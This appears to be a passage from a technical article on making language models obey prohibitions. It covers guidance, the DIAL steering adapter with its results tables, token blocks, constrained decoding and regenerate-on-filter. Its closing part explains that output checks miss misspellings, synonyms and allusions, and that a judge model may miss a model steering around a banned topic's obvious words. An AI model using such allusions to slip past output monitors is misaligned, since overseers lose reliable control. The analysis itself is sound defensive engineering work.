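Negative prompts can also backfire. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes earlier findings on image generators, which build a picture over many steps. A negative prompt applied in the middle steps could remove an unwanted feature, but one applied only in the early steps could add the feature to a picture that would otherwise have lacked it. Language models don't refine a whole text over many steps, so it is unclear whether they have a similar problem.

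### An adjustable level of adherence

Running the model twice per token is slow. *DIAL* (2026) trains a small network, called an adapter, to reproduce the effect of guidance in a single run. The adapter reads the instruction and a level α, which has the same role as γ, and edits the activations at one layer:

1. Take a request and an instruction, and choose a level between 0.5 and 2.
2. Let the model write a reply while the adapter steers it.
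3. At each token, calculate the probabilities that guidance would give at that level.
4. Train the adapter to bring the steered model's probabilities closer to them.

At each token, the adapter produces a direction u of length 1 and a threshold τ. If the activation's component along u is below τ, the edit raises it to τ:

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h·u)u

With u = (1, 0) and τ = 2, the activation (0, 1) becomes (2, 1), while (3, 1) stays the same. The adapter then sets how much of the resulting change in length is kept. Because it computes u and τ from the instruction's text, it can handle a new rule without a separately built vector, which removes one of the main practical drawbacks of steering.

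Changing the steering level gives finer control than changing the prompt. On Gemma 2 9B, the rating for how strongly replies expressed a concept rose steadily from 0.20 at α = 0.5 to 1.42 at α = 2. Telling the model in the prompt how strongly to follow the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 2, gave no such control. A low level is useful for an instruction such as "keep it short", but it makes a ban on a word fail more often, so only the upper part of the range is likely to matter for prohibitions.

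About 30% of the format and content instructions in the training data were negative. IFEval includes one clear ban, on commas. The table shows adherence on the 66 test cases for that ban, so each case counts for 1.5 points.

| Model | Prompt (%) | DIAL alone, α = 2 (%) | Prompt and DIAL, α = 1 (%) | Prompt and DIAL, α = 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.9 | 87.9 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 100 | 98.5 |
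| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.9 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 21.2 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 42.4 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 100 | 97.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ministral 8B | 39.4 | 66.7 | 36.4 | 60.6 |

At α = 2, adding DIAL to the written ban improved adherence in five models and left the sixth at 100%. This is the most direct evidence that strengthening a written prohibition inside the model can help. But at α = 1, DIAL slightly lowered adherence in the two models with the lowest adherence to begin with, and even at α = 2, Phi-4 used commas in more than half of its replies. The results don't show how DIAL affects forbidden words, because IFEval's keyword category combines them with required words and letter counts.

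The higher level made other results worse. On Gemma, adherence to rules about putting a word in a particular position fell from 89.5% with the prompt alone to 50.0% with the prompt and DIAL at α = 2. In tests with personas, the same combination lowered coherence from 84.2 to 68.1 out of 100. The researchers didn't report coherence for the comma ban.

Ordinary guidance sometimes did better than DIAL. On Phi-4, it raised the share of IFEval prompts for which the model followed every instruction from 61.7% to 72.5%, compared with at most 68.2% for the prompt and DIAL. But guidance cut Gemma's serving speed to between 41% and 86% of normal, depending on how many requests it handled at once, while DIAL kept it at 96% to 99%. The researchers left negative levels for future work. These would steer the model away from an instruction such as "mention Madrid".

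### Making a word impossible

A hard block sets the forbidden token's probability to zero before the software picks the next token, then rescales the others. If the token had probability p, the blocked prediction differs from the original by −log(1 − p), measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For p = 0.01, this is about 0.01, so the block hardly changes the text. For p = 0.9, it is about 2.3, and the model has to continue with something it would rarely have written.

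With a written ban in the prompt, the block changes the model's next-word probabilities less. If the instruction first lowers the word's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the distance between the probabilities before and after the block drops from 2.3 to about 0.1. The instruction also gives the model a chance to plan a sentence that doesn't need the word, whereas a block alone acts only when the model is about to write the word.

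A hard block on the single token "Madrid" can fail in the same way as a logit bias, because the model can still write the word as "Mad" and "rid". Blocking "Mad" everywhere would also rule out "Madison". Constrained decoding instead limits the tokens the model can choose at each step based on the text so far, so after "Mad" it blocks "rid" but allows "ison". If it checks every token against the end of the text, the exact string can never appear, however the model splits it.

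Blocking a word at the output guarantees that it won't appear, but can make the text worse because the block often comes too late. Suppose a user asks for a capital in southern Europe, and the model starts with "Mad" 60% of the time and "Lis" 40%. After "Mad", it continues with "rid" 99% of the time and "ras" 1%. After "Lis", it always continues with "bon".

| Method | "Madrid" (%) | "Madras" (%) | "Lisbon" (%) |
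|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 59.4 | 0.6 | 40 |
| Block "rid" after "Mad" | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Discard replies with "Madrid" and try again | 0 | 1.5 | 98.5 |

The block turns every "Madrid" answer into the name of an Indian city. Discarding whole replies instead preserves the model's relative preferences among the permitted ones, so the model nearly always gives the sensible answer. None of the direct comparisons of prompting and steering included a hard block, so nobody has measured how much it reduces fluency on the same prompts.

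Filtering and regenerating is the most widely available method, since even a customer with only API access can search the finished text. In the example, it takes about 2.5 attempts on average, and if attempts failed independently, five in a row would fail 7% of the time. Real failures cluster more than that, as Vasileva's repeated attempts showed, and a model that always picks the most probable token will normally repeat the same reply. The software therefore needs a fallback, such as a fixed refusal. It also can't show the user any part of a reply until the whole reply has passed the filter.

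These methods guarantee only what their check can recognise:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Block on one token | That token never appears | The same word spelled with other tokens |
| Constrained decoding | The exact string never appears | Misspellings, translations and synonyms |
| String filter on the finished text | No reply with the exact string reaches the user | Misspellings, translations and synonyms |
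| Judge model on the finished text | Nothing | Whatever the judge misclassifies |

A string filter for "Madrid" will pass "the Spanish capital" and "M-a-d-r-i-d". Adding strings to the filter catches more variants but also blocks more harmless text, as when a ban on "pot" blocks "potato".

A check for a banned topic has to assess meaning, so it can't guarantee that no violation gets through. A judge that catches 90% of violations would cut a 5% violation rate to 0.5%, as long as it catches all the kinds of violation the model produces equally well. But a model that has to avoid a topic's obvious words may turn to allusions, which a judge is most likely to miss.
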